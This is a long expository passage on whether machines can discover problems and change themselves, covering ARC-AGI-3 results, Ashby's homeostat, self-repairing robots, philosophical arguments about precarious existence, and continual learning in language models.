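When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private set, at 0.50 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10 per cent. These results looked like good evidence for Roli and colleagues' argument, because the models could write software and solve difficult mathematical problems but made almost no progress when nobody told them what the problem was.

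The systems that did better in an earlier contest, in 2025, relied largely on search. The winner, which scored 12.58 per cent on a few hidden games, learned which actions would change the picture and tried as many of these as it could. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as hoping to find a winning combination by chance, rather like the robot with the coconut. The contest rules made this possible by allowing a program up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

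The software around a model, called a harness, could also change its score. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with three of the public games in mind. It let the model run Python code to find and reorganise information from its earlier moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a version of another game, but the score in a further game stayed at 0. The foundation concluded that success on some games with a specially built harness does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

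But part of the early failure may have come from the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five public games to text, replacing the grid with short strings of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level in all five without knowing the rules. The text versions were not exact copies, and the public games are easier than the semi-private ones, so the result isn't directly comparable with 0.40 per cent. Still, a model that did so badly on the grids could discover hidden rules in another format.

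Scores then rose quickly. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between requests. With the standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes. A person solving a puzzle this way would forget everything after each move except what they had written down. A good note-taker could manage, but would sometimes lose track. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

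The setting also affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled Sol's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 per cent and Astra's 62.7 per cent. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

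Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That would be a serious objection if the adapter contained advice about the games, but ARC Prize describes it as only managing the model's memory. Human testers also remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, so the higher score is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, and the lower one for comparing it with other models.

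At its highest reasoning effort and with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost 18,817 dollars, or about 340 dollars a game, while each game a person attempted cost only about 13 dollars in fees, before bonuses.

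### Whether Astra left its small world

Jaeger and colleagues write that algorithms cannot identify or solve problems that their rules don't specify, "explicitly or implicitly". Nobody explicitly specified these problems to Astra. Whether the grid specified them implicitly depends on what "implicitly" means. Its 4,096 cells and 16 colours allow about 10⁴⁹³² pictures, and the grid does not determine which of their features matter.

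Astra also formed categories to suit each game. In s5i5, where the player adjusts coloured mechanisms, it kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which records a sequence of changes to the mechanisms in colours 8 and 10. Other researchers have designed agents around a similar idea. The agent in *Schema* (2026) writes programs that describe an unknown game, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compares several versions of a coding agent on the public games. A program that a model writes during play can contain variables that the model's developers never thought of. Roli and colleagues could reply that Astra learned ideas such as length and extension from its training text, but human testers also learned these ideas before they played the games.

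Astra's training data may also limit what its result shows. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on material resembling the foundation's earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those puzzles' code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it. OpenAI may likewise have trained Astra on many invented games. That could have taught Astra habits that work in most such games, such as trying every key and looking for an exit, though not the rules of a game it had never seen. The result would then still be good evidence that Astra can discover the rules of a new game, but weaker evidence that it can cope with other kinds of novelty.

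The games are also much tidier than the situations Roli and colleagues have in mind. Each has a fixed end, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. People built every game and checked that other people could solve it. In one example from Roli and colleagues, somebody plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork wrapped in a waxed rag and tapes it in place. Nobody guarantees that the materials in the house are good enough, or that the leak is worth fixing before the wiring. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

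Astra did not choose its goal, either. The designers decided what counted as winning, the prompt set that as the goal, and losing would have done the model no harm. The same was nearly true of the human testers, who received a fee for coming and only five dollars more for each game they solved. They accepted somebody else's goal, with almost nothing at stake, and still worked out what was relevant to it. So a player can make sense of a problem without having a vital interest in it. People may have acquired this ability only because their ancestors had to survive, as Jaeger and colleagues believe. Astra's success cannot refute that, because Astra learned from text written by people.

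## Machines that reorganise themselves after damage

GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of each game, but its machinery kept working throughout. Organisms often have to cope with damage to themselves. A dog that loses a leg, for example, usually adapts within its lifetime by learning to run on three. Since the 1940s, people have built machines that recover in a similar way. They directly test the claim that only living things change themselves.

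### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat in March 1948, using bomb-control units from the Royal Air Force. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes it as four connected units, each topped by a magnet that swings from side to side like a compass needle. Each unit sends the others a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre. These currents push the other magnets, which changes the currents those units send.

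The magnets' next movements depend on how strongly each current pushes them and in which direction. With some settings, they come to rest at the centre and return there if disturbed, while with others every movement drives them further out.

Ashby gave each unit of his homeostat a rotary switch with 25 positions, each with different settings taken from a table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back within the limit. Four switches allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and trying them all at that rate would take between 9 and 14 days. But the homeostat keeps the first combination that works, and in the tests Ashby describes with one or two units, it needed between one and four attempts.

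Ashby called this ultrastability, meaning that a system reaches stability by changing its own settings. He compared it with an ordinary automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects the autopilot the wrong way round, it makes a small roll worse and keeps doing so. A homeostat connected the wrong way round would also make the roll worse at first, but once the plane had tilted too far, the homeostat would start changing its settings and, with luck, find one that levelled the plane in time.

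In one test with two units, Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and the magnets moved away from the centre. The switch moved once, which happened to reverse the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 as well, and the pair became stable again. Ashby also trained the homeostat to move magnet 2 the opposite way whenever he moved magnet 1. He punished it by forcing a third magnet to its limit each time this didn't happen, and after two punishments it responded as he wanted.

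Ashby argued that whether the homeostat changes its rules, or only its state under fixed rules, depends on which parts we count. The machine has eight variables and one unchanging law if we include the switches, but if we watch only the magnets, the law they follow changes every time a switch moves. He thought the same was true of animals, and that this could reconcile biologists who considered animals fully determined with those who saw spontaneous change in them.

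The homeostat changes its own connections, but its rule for when to change them stays the same. Ashby set its standard of success by choosing the 45-degree limit. The machine has no predictive model, since it responds only after something has gone wrong.

### Keeping what already works

Trial and error of this kind takes far too long in a large system. Ashby imagined one with a thousand variables, each with a one-in-two chance of becoming stable in any given second. If they must all become stable in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries.

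Suppose instead that the variables become stable one after another and stay stable. Each takes 2 seconds on average, so the whole system takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If they all search at the same time, and each still stays stable once it succeeds, the system takes only about 11 seconds. (Ashby printed eight minutes and half a second for these two cases, which doesn't fit his own formulas, but his conclusion still holds.) So a large system can adapt quickly only if it can keep partial successes. Crystals grow for the same reason, because a molecule, once attached, stays attached while others are still moving about.

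The homeostat can't keep an old adaptation while it acquires a new one, because a change in any unit disturbs all the others. When it returns to an earlier environment, it has to start again, whereas a child who learns two times three still remembers two times two. A single setting could suit several environments, but it would be hard to find. Ashby supposed that each setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any one environment, and that finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average. Finding a setting that suits them all would then take 100 seconds for three environments and more than three billion centuries for twenty.

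One remedy is to divide the system into parts that adapt separately. A sea anemone seems to work a little like this. If an experimenter offers one side of its mouth both meat and paper soaked in meat juice, that side learns to reject the paper, but the other side still accepts it. Separate parts learn quickly but can't coordinate, so Ashby then studied systems whose parts affect one another only some of the time.

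Living things can search surprisingly well. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes flatworms whose heads disintegrate in a barium solution. The worms then grow new heads that work normally in barium, a problem their ancestors had not faced. They do this by changing the activity of a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. Switching genes on and off at random until everything worked at once would take something like Ashby's 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, so something must narrow the search.

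### Robots that test a movement before making it

The homeostat has to try every setting on itself. Ashby pointed out that this makes it useless where a single wrong move is fatal. He added that animals often fail in such cases too, which is why traps work. A robot with a model of its own body can try a movement in simulation first.

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a robot that could reorganise itself after damage. It had four legs, eight motors and sensors that measured how its body tilted. They gave its program a list of the robot's parts but not their arrangement. The robot made a movement and recorded the tilt, and the program generated several models of the body that could explain the result. The program then chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because the outcome would eliminate more of them.

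After 16 test movements, the program used the best model to find a gait in simulation, and the robot walked. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot made more test movements, revised the model and found a different gait. The method identified the correct arrangement of parts in fewer than half of the trials, but it did better than when the robot chose its test movements at random.

This robot anticipates by Rosen's definition, because it uses a predictive model of itself to choose a gait. It built the model from its own movements, without being told which leg was shorter. Ashby (1956) argued that a machine can eventually show more design than its designer put in, provided it uses information from its own experience. The damaged robot's gait is a good example, although people still supplied the parts list, the simulator and the goal of moving forward.

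In 2015, Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret described a six-legged robot that adapted to damage without diagnosing it. Before any damage occurred, a computer spent about two weeks simulating the intact robot and mapping different gaits, sorted by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. Five levels for each of six legs give 5⁶, or 15,625, kinds of gait, and the computer found usable examples of about 13,000 of them.

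The damaged robot tries a promising gait from the map, measures its speed, and corrects the predictions for similar gaits. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the map predicts a speed of 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.29 for B and 0.25 for C. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.10, which is 0.20 below the prediction. If B has a similarity to A of 0.8, its predicted speed drops by 0.8 × 0.20, to 0.13. If C has a similarity of only 0.1, its predicted speed drops to 0.23, so the robot tries C next. The real program also gives some preference to gaits whose predicted speeds are less certain, and stops when it has found a gait at least 90 per cent as fast as the highest speed predicted for the remaining gaits.

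With this method, the robot took less than two minutes to find a way to walk after losing a leg or suffering other damage. It learns something about thousands of gaits from one trial, so it avoids most of the waiting in Ashby's calculation. The map resembles the inherited responses of *E. coli* in that an evolutionary search produced it before the robot needed it. The robot can correct the map from its own experience, however, whereas a single bacterium cannot correct its inherited preparation for maltose. If no stored gait suits the damage, the robot has nothing better to try.

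More recent robots have learned about their bodies from video. In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues had a robot arm move at random for about three hours in front of five cameras. A neural network learned to predict which points in space the arm would occupy for any position of its motors, with an error of about 1 per cent of the space the arm could reach. Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson reported in 2025 that a short video from an ordinary camera could be enough to learn such a model, and that the robot could use it to detect damage and adjust.

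The same year, Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues used video to control robots that are hard to describe mathematically, such as a soft hand driven by air pressure. Their network learned from several cameras how each command moved each visible point of the robot. After that, it needed only one camera to control the robot. They had to retrain the network for each new robot.

Other controllers can handle bodies they have never encountered. In 2025, Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal presented LocoFormer, a single neural network trained in simulation on a great variety of randomly generated robots. It could control unfamiliar robots with legs or wheels and compensate for failed motors. It also used its experience of earlier falls to do better on later attempts, without any change to its weights.

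Animals can cope with unfamiliar bodies without such training. Pezzulo and Levin mention tadpoles that developed with an eye that researchers had transplanted onto the tail. The eye's nerve connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles could use it to learn from light. Unlike LocoFormer, which had practised with many strange bodies, the tadpoles had no ancestors with eyes on their tails.

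### Robots that take up parts

All these robots adapt by moving differently, so the broken leg stays broken until a person repairs it. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) wanted robots that could also take up new parts and get rid of broken ones. They required the robot to grow without physical help from anything except robots made of the same components, and they allowed people to supply only energy and robot parts.

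Truss Links are 280-gram robotic bars that can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres and join to form larger machines. The magnets at their ends turn freely, so the links can join at many angles. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, three links formed a triangle and three others formed a star. The two shapes joined into a flat diamond with a tail, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster down a 10-degree slope.

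The robots could also recover from falls. In one test, a star fell off a 30-centimetre ledge and came apart completely, but regained its shape in about three minutes. A diamond with a tail broke in two and took more than four minutes to rejoin. Other attempts failed because links rolled away or flew down the ramp.

To test whether a tetrahedron could replace a broken part, the researchers treated its walking stick as though the battery had run out. The tetrahedron attached itself to a spare link, the old stick let go and rolled down the slope, and the robot toppled over twice to get into position. About six minutes later, it was walking with the new stick. Tetrahedra could also help make others by lifting the middle of a flat shape while its free ends joined up. The researchers needed dozens of trials to find a suitable set-up, after which this worked in three of ten attempts.

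The two conditions rule out physical help, but they allow a person to decide where each link should go. In every physical experiment, an operator controlled the links from a keyboard, in some cases by starting pre-programmed movements. The researchers also built the slopes, the ledge and an obstacle for the diamond to lean against as it folded. They adjusted these over 37 attempts, and the operator had to learn how to do the folding.

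To find out what the links could form without an operator, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which the links received random commands for 20 minutes. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of them, but no tetrahedron formed. Ashby's argument explains this difference well. The magnets preserve partial successes, because two joined links usually stay together while the others move. But folding the diamond into a tetrahedron takes several movements in the right order, and nothing holds the tail in place between them. Wyder and colleagues expect that random movement would eventually produce a tetrahedron too, but the simulations don't show how long that would take.

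Wyder and colleagues have shown that a robot can change its own structure in a way that makes it more capable, but this process is only loosely a "metabolism". A cell breaks down food and builds new enzymes and membranes from it, whereas these robots make none of their own parts. They attach finished ones, each with its own motors and batteries, that people made for more than 200 dollars apiece.

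### What a cell stands to lose

The simple claim that machines can't change themselves is therefore false. They can change their connections, their models and even the number of their limbs. But none of these machines changed its standard of success. A better argument that machines differ from organisms is about this standard and why it matters to the system that has to meet it.

The philosopher Hans Jonas made an early version of this argument. In the 1950s, engineers and scientists attributed purposes to machines that correct their own errors, such as homing torpedoes. Jonas objected that they had confused serving a purpose with having one, since a torpedo serves the purpose of the crew that fired it. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that a living thing is different because its existence depends on its own activity. An organism has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings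 or it will die, whereas a stone goes on existing if it does nothing.

Maturana and Varela called this kind of activity autopoiesis, in which a system continually produces the parts and the boundary that make it up. A cell, for example, makes its own membrane, and the membrane holds together the enzymes that the cell needs to make more membrane. Autopoiesis resembles Rosen's closure to efficient causation but adds a physical boundary.

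Together, these ideas form the argument from precarious existence. A cell exists only while its processes keep rebuilding it, and they will stop if conditions are bad enough. So some conditions are bad for the cell itself, whatever anyone else thinks of them. On this view, the cell's standards are its own because it stops existing if it fails to meet them.

Ashby chose the homeostat's standards, and the machine's survival does not depend on meeting them. He used the term "essential variables" for quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to survive, such as body temperature. The positions of the magnets play this part in the homeostat, but a homeostat with its magnets at 60 degrees is in no more danger than one with its magnets at the centre. Ashby could have rewired it to search for settings that kept the magnets away from the centre, and it would have lasted just as long.

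### Why Di Paolo adds adaptivity

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) accepts that living things have standards of their own but argues that autopoiesis is not enough to explain them. A system either produces itself or doesn't, so a starving cell is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies. Autopoiesis can therefore explain why death is a failure, but not why hunger, illness or fatigue is worse than health.

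He therefore adds adaptivity, a living system's ability to regulate itself before it reaches the limits of its survival. The system has to respond differently depending on whether it is moving towards a limit or away from it, and when it is moving towards one, its response has to tend to turn it back. *E. coli* does something like this when it tumbles less often because conditions are improving, long before it is in danger of starving.

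A system can be at risk of ceasing to exist without responding to that risk. A candle flame melts the wax and draws in the air it needs to keep burning, and it goes out if either runs short, but it does nothing differently as the wax runs low. An organism may have only part of the ability to respond to danger. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl who was insensitive to pain. She had injured her elbow without complaint, and her mother several times found her leaning against a hot stove. Her body still produced itself as other people's do, but she lacked an important warning of harm.

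Ashby had already written that an organism's internal switches have to operate before its essential variables reach the limits compatible with life. Machines can easily be built to act before a limit is reached, as a phone does in a simple way when it dims its screen because the battery is low. Adaptivity therefore distinguishes organisms from machines only if crossing the limit would end the system's own existence, so Di Paolo needs something like autopoiesis as well as adaptivity.

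He had also shown that a system can reorganise itself even when it has nothing to gain or lose. In 2000, he evolved simulated robots that approached lights. The connections between their artificial neurons changed only when a neuron's activity left a permitted range, an idea he took from Ashby. When he swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots at first moved away from the lights, but some later began to approach them again. The robots had never experienced the swap during their evolution, and failing to reach the lights did them no harm.

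Supporters of the enactive approach, which treats the mind as the activity of a living body in its surroundings, have developed the argument further. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) write that the label "autopoietic enactivism" can mislead, because the main ideas extend Maturana and Varela's theory and perhaps depart from it. The difference is considerable, since Maturana and Varela called living things machines and denied that they have purposes. *Living systems* compares Maturana's and the enactive approach to this question, and asks whether living things differ from the rest of nature in a way that requires us to speak of purposes and values.

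Barrett thinks adaptivity clarifies how producing oneself is linked to making sense of the world but leaves the nature of value unresolved. A sceptic can grant that a cell tends to avoid death without granting that death is bad for it. But even if we avoid the word "value", a cell still differs physically from a homeostat in that it stops existing when it fails.

### Three replies on behalf of machines

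The simplest reply is that organisms didn't choose their standards either. A mammal, for example, doesn't choose its normal body temperature. Ashby wrote that inheritance has to fix the essential variables of each species, and argued that natural selection could build an ultrastable organism through many small mutations. If a machine's standards can't be its own because a designer set them, it is hard to see how an animal's can be its own when they come from natural selection.

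Di Paolo's side can answer that the origin of the standard doesn't matter, only what happens when the system fails to meet it. That answer is right, but it makes the standard the system's "own" only in the sense that it concerns the system's survival, and many of the things organisms strive for are not about their own survival. Pacific salmon swim up rivers to spawn and die soon afterwards. Spawning counts as success for a salmon because of natural selection, even though it doesn't help the salmon survive. The argument from precarious existence therefore explains why a salmon swims upstream much less well than it explains why starving is bad for it.

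Bongard, who had worked on the robot with the damaged leg, and the biologist Michael Levin replied differently in 2021, arguing that the contrast between living things and machines depends on an outdated idea of machines as rigid, predictable devices that their designers fully understand. Modern machines can learn, evolve in simulation and surprise the people who built them. In the paper with Pezzulo, Levin places organisms and machines on one continuum. He treats intelligence there as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, and counts even a simple set-point, such as a thermostat's temperature, as a goal.

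This reply counters the claim that machines can only do what their designers had in mind. It is weaker against the argument from precarious existence, because an unpredictable machine may still have nothing to lose. Pezzulo and Levin also acknowledge that machines don't yet solve problems as flexibly as organisms do, and they attribute part of the difference to the way living bodies assemble and continually rebuild themselves.

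Bongard and Levin have a better example in xenobots, which they introduced with Sam Kriegman and Douglas Blackiston in 2020. These are tiny moving clusters of frog cells. A computer searched for useful shapes by simulated evolution, and the researchers then built some of them by hand. Xenobots can heal after a cut, and they die when they run out of stored energy. They show that something deliberately designed can have its own survival at stake. But their cells were alive before they were made into xenobots, so they don't show that a computer or an ordinary robot could have the same kind of stake.

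In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots a stake in their own survival by making them vulnerable, whereas engineers usually try to make robots tough. They suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could register damage to its body and act to keep itself within safe limits. They thought this might give robots a source of motivation and a way to evaluate their own behaviour, comparable to feelings. They had not built such a robot.

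In 2022, they and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in a neural network that recognised pictures of digits and clothes. The network's response to each picture affected its learning rate, which is how much each example could change its weights. Poor recognition could therefore damage its ability to learn. This feedback helped when the researchers kept changing which label belonged to which kind of picture, and helped most when they changed the labels fastest.

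The system in this experiment can lose some of its own abilities, which is a greater loss than the homeostat can suffer. However, the researchers decided which pictures would help the system and which would harm it, and they could have swapped the two by editing a few lines of code, whereas redefining food can't save a starving cell. The researchers could also restore a damaged network from a copy.

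### A machine with something to lose

These cases suggest what a machine would need to have a stake of its own. Its continued operation would have to depend on something that wears out or runs down unless the machine acts. The machine would have to detect this decline early enough to respond. And failure would have to destroy or permanently weaken the machine itself, not just lower a score that somebody else cares about.

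A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low meets only part of this requirement. If it doesn't reach the charger, it stops, but it works as well as before once somebody plugs it in. The same is true of a Truss Link that lets go of its neighbours because its battery is low.

Being able to restart doesn't by itself rule a machine out, because some animals can restart too. Tardigrades, animals less than about a millimetre long, can dry out almost completely, stop nearly all metabolism and recover years later when they get wet. But they can recover only if their structure stays intact while they are dry.

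A more convincing case would be a robot in a remote desert that has to keep its solar panels clean. Suppose it needs a learned model of its own worn joints to do this, and the only copy is in a memory that fades without power. If it lets dust build up, it loses power and then the model, so it can no longer clean the panels and can't recover. That would be a failure whatever anyone thought of the robot. If its owners kept a copy of the model, they could build a replacement, but it is debatable whether this would save the original. A bacterium that starves still dies, even though its sister cells have nearly the same genes.

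The desert robot would meet the three conditions but not Di Paolo's full requirement, because it doesn't make its own panels, motors or memory. It would have to produce and replace the parts that do the regulating, as a cell does. To make those parts from raw materials, it would need a small factory inside it that could also repair itself.

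## Language models that stop learning, and attempts to let them change themselves

The desert robot would need to keep revising its model of its joints as they wore out. Most language models can't revise themselves like this, because developers stop adjusting the weights before anyone starts using the model. This seems to support one of the oldest objections to thinking machines, that they do only what people have told them to do.

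### From Lovelace to the checkers program

Ada Lovelace made the objection in 1843, in notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She knew that the engine could calculate numbers nobody had calculated before and change its procedure when a certain condition arose, but a person had to specify that condition. The engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", she wrote, and had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". She meant that it could not discover a truth unless people had shown it how, which is a different sense of "anticipating" from Rosen's.

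Turing (1950) replied that machines often surprised him. He attributed this largely to his own hasty predictions, but he thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a short program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

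Turing's better reply was that a machine could learn. He proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind rather than an adult's, then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. Learning would change only the machine's less important rules, which hold for a time, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. This explains how a machine could learn even though its basic rules, which determine how it will react whatever happens to it, never change. He also expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which makes it odd to say that the machine does only what we know how to order it to do.

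By 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described how such programs worked. They scored each possible move by a weighted set of factors, such as the pieces it would gain. From time to time they paused to calculate which weights would have fitted the games they had won, then used those weights in later play. After 10 to 20 hours they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and he rejected the common view that a machine can produce only what has been put into it.

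Samuel defended that view four months later in the same journal. He wrote that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer has specified (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He didn't change his mind, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a later comment on an essay by Wiener, he still complained of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

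Samuel was right about the aim. He had given the program the factors, the rule for adjusting their weights and the goal of winning, and no amount of play would have changed any of these. But he can't have put in the skill that beat him, because he didn't have it himself; the program acquired it from the games. Samuel could not have found that skill by reading his own program, even if one holds that it was implicit in the rules, as Roli and colleagues do for neural networks.

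### Changing the weights and changing the context

The weights in Samuel's program were few enough to list, while a language model has billions, but training changes them in much the same spirit. Take a model with a single weight, w, which predicts y by multiplying x by w. Its training data are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). A common measure of its total error, L, is half the sum of the squared differences between its predictions and the right answers. Training then takes a gradient step:

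new w = w − s·(dL/dw)

Here dL/dw, the gradient, is the rate at which the error grows as w increases, and s sets the size of the step. For each pair, the gradient is (wx − y)x. If w starts at zero, the two pairs give −2 and −8, so the total is −10. If s is 0.2, the new weight is 2, and the model predicts y = 6 when x = 3.

A language model with fixed weights can get the same answer if someone writes the two pairs into its context and asks about 3. This is called in-context learning, and for several years it was unclear how it could work. A possible explanation comes from attention, the operation these networks use to combine information from different parts of the context. Attention measures how well each earlier item matches the current one, then adds up the items' contributions, weighted by how well they match.

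Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a simplified form of attention can imitate a gradient step. In the example, the question is 3, so it matches the first pair with a strength of 3 × 1, or 3, and the second with a strength of 3 × 2, or 6. Multiplying these strengths by the pairs' answers, 2 and 4, gives 6 and 24, which add up to 30. A fifth of that is 6. Gradient descent does the same multiplications in a different order:

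0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) × 3 = 6

So the network behaves as though it had learned that w is 2, but it never calculates or stores w.

With a smaller step size of 0.1, the first step would give a prediction of 3. The next two would give 4.5 and 5.25, halving the remaining error each time. Von Oswald and colleagues found that several layers of attention can carry out such a series, one step per layer. They also trained small networks on problems of this type without specifying a solution method. A one-layer network learned to make almost exactly the same predictions as a gradient step, and deeper networks learned an improved version of gradient descent.

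However, these networks handled only simple numerical problems, and most of them lacked softmax, the part of ordinary attention that turns match strengths into positive shares adding up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only part of what happens in larger models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two kinds of learning in LLaMa-7B, a real language model with 7 billion weights, and found that the two changed its predictions in different ways. They regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

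*Learning without training* (2025) makes a more general claim that doesn't depend on gradient descent. It holds that adding a context has exactly the same effect on a network's output as leaving it out and making a certain small change to the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight of 2. Without the context, the input is 3 and the output is 6. The context raises the input to 4.5, so the output is 9. The output would also be 9 if the input stayed at 3 and the weight rose from 2 to 3. The weight change is only a way of describing the computation, and the computer never makes it.

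A language model has fixed rules and a changing state if we count the context as part of the system, but its rules appear to change with every new sentence if we leave the context out. Ashby said much the same about his homeostat, whose law changed or stayed the same depending on which parts one counted as the system.

Either way, the model loses what it has learned when the context is gone. Suppose a user teaches a model the rules of a family card game, plays a few rounds and starts a new conversation. The model adapted during the first conversation, but it has no record of the game in the second. An external memory can prevent this if the harness saves notes and later copies the relevant ones back into the context.

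*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models, recommends storing new information as notes first and changing the weights only for what proves stable. This is sensible, because deleting a mistaken note is much easier than removing a mistake from billions of weights. But notes help only as far as the unchanged weights can use them, just as a person with excellent notes on riding a bicycle may still be unable to ride one.

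### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model, but this can destroy what it has already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model takes two inputs, a and b, and predicts w₁a + w₂b. It has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 0), with weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. We now train it to output 5 for (1, 1). Its current output is 2, which is too low. Both inputs are 1, so gradient descent raises the two weights equally, until they reach 3.5 and 1.5. The model now outputs 5 for (1, 1), but its output for (1, 0) has changed from 2 to 3.5.

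Weights of 2 and 3 would have given the correct answer to both questions. Training did not find them because the new data did not include the old fact. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual remedies: limiting how much the weights can change, retraining on stored examples of earlier tasks, and training the new model to reproduce the old one's behaviour. In the example, training on the old and new facts together would produce weights of 2 and 3.

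A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. For each kind, it trained on 600 photographs and was tested on another 100. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The network scored up to 89 per cent on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about as well as a far simpler network with no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder. As training went on, more and more units had stopped responding to anything, and the remaining ones had become less varied.

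Dohare and colleagues prevented most of the decline with a method they called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a very small number of little-used units to random values. The network therefore needed a steady supply of fresh, unspecialised units. This is a little like a body replacing worn cells, although a programmer had to add the rule for resetting units.

These experiments used networks much smaller than current language models. Results from the autumn of 2026 are more encouraging, at least about forgetting. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that protects the directions in which each block of weights acts most strongly and confines new learning to the others. In the two-weight example, this would be like holding w₁ at 2 and changing only w₂, which leads directly to the solution that fits both facts. The method works better as models and datasets grow,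 and it nearly eliminates forgetting in large models.

Forgetting may also be more localised than researchers had thought. A language model uses a separate set of numbers to score each text fragment that could come next. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of several models during further training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the numbers for fragments that rarely appeared in the new text. In models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, a small change to the training procedure reduced forgetting by 39.4 to 67.9 per cent. Correcting the same numbers after training reversed less than 5 per cent of the forgetting.

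Rehearsal still works well. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights, in stages, to turn requests into instructions for managing networked computers. Without rehearsal, the model forgot so much in one series of stages that it finished no better than a program that copied the answer to the most similar training example. With rehearsal, it performed almost as well as a model trained on all the stages together.

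New text often repeats some of the old material, which serves as rehearsal. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated six models with more recent web text, and five of them also got better at questions about the earlier period. Successive collections of web pages overlap considerably, so the new data repeated a lot of the old. Earlier experiments often made forgetting look worse than it would be in practice, because they gave the network tasks with nothing in common.

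A model must remain able to learn as well as avoid forgetting, since freezing its weights would prevent forgetting completely. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces forgetting and loss of plasticity to the same cause. Each update changes predictions other than the one it was meant to improve, either through a sharp conflict or through many small effects that add up. Over time, updates also change how strongly later training can affect the network. If that is right, a model that has just learned something without forgetting may still have become harder to train.

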